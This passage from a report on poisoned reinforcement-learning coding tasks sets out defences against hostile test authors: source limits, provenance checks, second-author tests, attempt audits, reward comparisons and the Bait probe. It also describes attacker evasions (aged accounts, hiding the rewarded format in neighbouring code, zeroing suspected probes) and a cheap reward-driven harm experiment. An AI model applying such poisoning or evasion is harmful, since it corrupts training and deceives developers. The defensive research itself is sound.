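The real losses would be larger, because many repositories supply fewer tasks than the limit. But a developer can avoid most of this loss by applying the limit to each training run instead of the whole collection. SWE-Universe covers 52,960 repositories, so a run of 10,000 tasks could take each one from a different repository. An outsider would then need about 1,059 repositories to get 200 seeded tasks into the run by chance, however many tasks each repository supplied. Without the limit, about 80 repositories with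 200 tasks each would be enough.

An attacker can get around a limit per repository by opening more repositories, and a limit per owner by using more accounts, which are easy to get, as the fake star campaigns showed. The limit still forces the attacker to write many believable projects instead of one very productive one, and writing them is the most demanding part of the attack. A limit per contributor would also cover someone who sends small fixes to many established projects, but the pipeline would have to record who wrote each set of tests.

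### Checking who wrote a task, and whether it has changed

The Alibaba team records the origin of each of its roughly 32,000 candidate tasks, along with the status of the task's grader. *One to More, More to One* presents this as part of building the collection, without suggesting that any author might be hostile. For security, the useful details would be which accounts reported the problem, wrote the tests and approved the change. Developers could easily collect these while scraping the project, but might be unable to recover them after someone deletes it.

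With those details, a pipeline could require accounts to be a certain age, or the people involved to have contributed to unrelated projects. This is also untested. It would catch hurried attackers, but it would be weaker against someone who waited a year or bought old accounts, and it would fail against an account stolen from a maintainer, because the account's history is genuine. It would also exclude honest newcomers. Developers might do better to use account history to decide which tasks to examine first than to reject tasks automatically.

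Pinned versions and content hashes, which the hubs already offer, protect only against tasks that change after a review. Prime Intellect also keeps the 14,600 terminal tasks from one collection in a versioned registry, each with a prebuilt container image. *Signed RL Environments* adds the useful rule that a corrected task gets a new version number and must pass the release gate again. Even if the first version was hostile, pinning lets an investigator retrieve the exact tests that a model trained on.

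### Tests from a second author

If someone other than the author writes a second set of tests using only the issue, the developer can run the same patches against both sets. A patch that repairs the backup program correctly and logs a sentence would pass the independent tests but fail the author's, which would expose the extra requirement in the author's tests.

The second writer shouldn't see the author's patch or tests, because that writer might treat the labelled fields as part of the job. This rules out the method used in SWE-Universe and OpenSWE, where the agent that writes new tests works with the gold patch and usually the project's tests too. Xiaomi has agents write tests for programming requests from its own employees, but those requests involve no outside author.

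The other obstacle is test quality. In Rajan's repair experiment, most of the tests that models wrote rejected the reference fix, so an independent test that conflicts with the author's may be wrong. A person or another model has to read the issue and decide which test is right, and nobody has measured how often they would decide correctly when the author was trying to mislead them.

### Comparing the tests with the issue

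Screening is the most widely adopted defence aimed at the tasks themselves, although developers adopted it to catch carelessly written tests. The Qwen team uses an agent to remove tasks whose tests don't match their descriptions. Xiaomi's version, described in *MiMo-V2.6*, looks better suited to catching tasks planted by an attacker because it checks real attempts at the tasks.

A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then receives the problem, the tests, the reference patch, and each attempt's patch, test results and full log. It first works out what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its judgment with the reward. The tests may be too permissive if it judges a passing attempt wrong, or too specific if it judges a failing attempt correct. Xiaomi revises or removes tests that require things the task never mentioned.

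This would have a good chance of catching the log test. In the earlier example, four of the model's eight attempts were good repairs that failed because they logged a sentence. At that rate, four attempts would include at least one such repair about 94% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise that repair as correct, and might reject it because the reference patch uses labelled fields instead. *MiMo-V2.6* describes no trial with deliberately hostile tests.

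An author who expected the audit could mention labelled fields in the issue. This would pass the audit, but the author would lose most of the benefit, because training does little to strengthen a habit that is already in the instructions. The author might do best to put the format in neighbouring code, where an auditor could reasonably excuse it as a project convention, though that would mostly teach the model to follow conventions.

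The comparison wouldn't work against every kind of poisoned task. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the prompts were malicious but the grader had not been tampered with, so a developer would have to screen the prompts.

### Comparing rewards with and without a habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the goblin habit mentioned earlier to its cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Investigators later compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality stood out, scoring the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

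Developers could apply the same comparison to a suspicious source of coding tasks. For each task, they would subtract the average reward of attempts without the habit from that of attempts with it. In the backup example, the attempts with labelled fields average 1 and the others average 0, which is the largest possible difference. The method reuses attempts the developer has already run. It can mislead if good programming habits occur together, for example if attempts with tidy logs also tend to contain better repairs. Even so, a large difference that appeared mainly in one owner's repositories would deserve attention.

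But someone has to notice the habit first. OpenAI had complaints from users and staff about a conspicuous word, and it still found the cause too late for its next model, GPT-5.5, which had already started training. A slight preference for one software package over another might never produce a complaint.

The case also shows that a narrow reward can have broad effects. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This suggests that a habit learned from one group of projects might spread to others, although a figure of speech may spread more easily than a coding convention.

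### Training without the suspicious source

A more direct test is to train two models, one with the source and one without it, and compare their behaviour. Guo and colleagues did this in the laboratory, where they knew which prompts were poisoned. The comparison revealed the poisoning only when they supplied the trigger. Without the trigger, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.9 on safety after poisoned training on coding tasks and 34.1 after clean training, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the source was harmless.

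An untriggered shift should be easier to see, but finding its source could be very expensive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. If a developer suspected that one of SWE-Universe's 52,960 repositories was responsible and halved the list with each training run, finding it would take about 16 runs, or more than $14 million at the smaller model's cost. This search would probably fail if the attacker had spread the tasks over many repositories, because both halves would then contain some of them.

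Training a small model on the suspicious source alone might be a cheaper first step. Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts had nearly the same effect without any clean tasks mixed in, so isolating a source needn't make poisoning harder to detect. Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air on one collection of scraped tasks in two days on six multi-GPU machines, and training a smaller model on a few hundred tasks should take much less compute. No developer has reported using this method to look for a hostile source.

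### Probing the reward with deliberately bad answers

The closest thing to a tested defence against a hostile reward comes from the part of the industry that trains models as a service, where the customer supplies the tasks and computes the rewards on its own machines. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Bait* that a customer can abuse this arrangement. For as little as $20, they used the commercial service Tinker to train an open model with rewards for harmful answers. The model's harmfulness score on HarmBench, a standard safety test, rose from 0.25 to 79.20.

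Their defence is called Bait. The service first trains a separate model that readily gives harmful answers. During the customer's training run, it secretly replaces some of the main model's answers with harmful ones, by default 6 in a group of 24, and sends the whole group to be scored. It then computes

δ = (mean reward of the planted answers) − (mean reward of the model's own answers)

If δ is zero or more, the service treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so training discourages what the customer tried to encourage. The service never trains on the planted answers.

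Huang and colleagues tested this by mixing harmful requests, a fifth of the total by default, with three kinds of harmless tasks.

| Harmless task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EZPoints, a number-card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld, simulated household chores | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
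| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In the card game, the protected model ended up about as safe as before training, when it scored 6.75. Results for the other two tasks varied a lot between runs. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups with harmful rewards.

It also raised many false alarms, at first flagging as many as 75% of harmless groups. These did little damage because most occurred when every answer had earned zero, and reversing a group of zeros changes nothing. Training took 3.8% longer and needed 46.7% more graphics memory.

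The researchers then tested their defence against an attacker who suspects that the highest-scoring answers are planted and gives them zero. This raised the share of missed groups from about 5% to about 30%, but the model didn't become more harmful, because the attacker was also withholding rewards from the model's own harmful answers. With only one planted answer per group, the same tactic raised the harmfulness score from 6.1 to 13.7. All models in the defence experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

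Bait would not carry over unchanged to scraped or shared coding tasks, because it depends on knowing in advance which behaviour to guard against. Harmful answers are a familiar category, so the service can train a model to produce them, but nobody would think to do the same for labelled fields unless they already suspected that format.

The comparison with the model's own answers would also cause errors. Suppose the backup program had a fair test, and a developer planted six correct repairs with labelled fields to check whether the test favoured them. All six would pass. If three-quarters of the model's own attempts passed, δ would be +0.25, so Bait would reverse the rewards and discourage good repairs.

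A fairer probe would use pairs of patches that differ only in the suspected feature. For example, two repairs might be identical except that one logs a sentence and the other logs labelled fields. An unpoisoned test would reward both equally, while the hostile test would give the first 0 and the second 1. This probe is still an untested proposal, but it suits coding tasks because the developer usually has the tests as files and can run the pairs before training, without hiding them from anyone. Developers can also prepare pairs for the behaviours that would matter most, such as known security weaknesses or a preference for a particular package, and reuse the idea across many projects. Secrecy would matter if the environment ran on its author's servers, where the author could watch for probes.

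### What a developer can afford to check

Hashes, account records and limits on sources require only bookkeeping, so a pipeline can apply them to every task. The cost of the other checks depends mainly on whether they require generating new attempts. Two published cost figures give a rough idea.

| Check | Published cost | 6,275 tasks | 24,667 tasks | 807,693 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
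| Compare one existing patch per task with the gold patch | $2.51 for 384 patches (Rajan) | About $40 | About $160 | About $5,300 |
| Make four new attempts per task | $576,000 for 45,320 tasks (Fu and colleagues) | About $80,000 | About $310,000 | About $10.3 million |

The sizes are those of Prime Intellect's cleaned version of SWE-rebench V2, the coding tasks DeepSeek lists for one model, and SWE-Universe. The cheaper check treats the gold patch as correct, so it would usually miss a hostile author. The price of the attempts doesn't include paying an auditor to read them.

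A developer can save most of the larger sum by auditing attempts from the training run itself. Xiaomi already makes 16 attempts at each task, and its grading models read many of them. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning cost, or about $330,000. The graders mostly check for cheating and rank the attempts that passed. Having them also flag correct attempts that failed would add relatively little to that cost.

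People can check only a sample of a collection as large as SWE-Universe. The SWE-bench Pro V2 maintainers spent about 50 minutes on each task they repaired or retired, and checking all of SWE-Universe at that pace would take about 680,000 hours. Sampling works much better on the tasks chosen for a training run than on the whole collection. If an outsider had poisoned 200 of SWE-Universe's tasks, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. If all 200 were in a training run of 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 150 from that run would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

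The reviewer would then have to recognise the planted test. Liu and colleagues' audit classed 17.6% of tasks as over-specific, so a sample of 500 from that run might contain 88 careless tests and, say, 10 planted ones. A developer could drop them all without proving which were planted. To find the rest of an attack, the reviewer could group tests by the unstated requirements they enforce. Honest programmers' requirements should vary, whereas an attacker needs many tasks to reward the same thing. Searching for the same unstated requirement across unrelated repositories would target this repetition directly, but that too remains untested.
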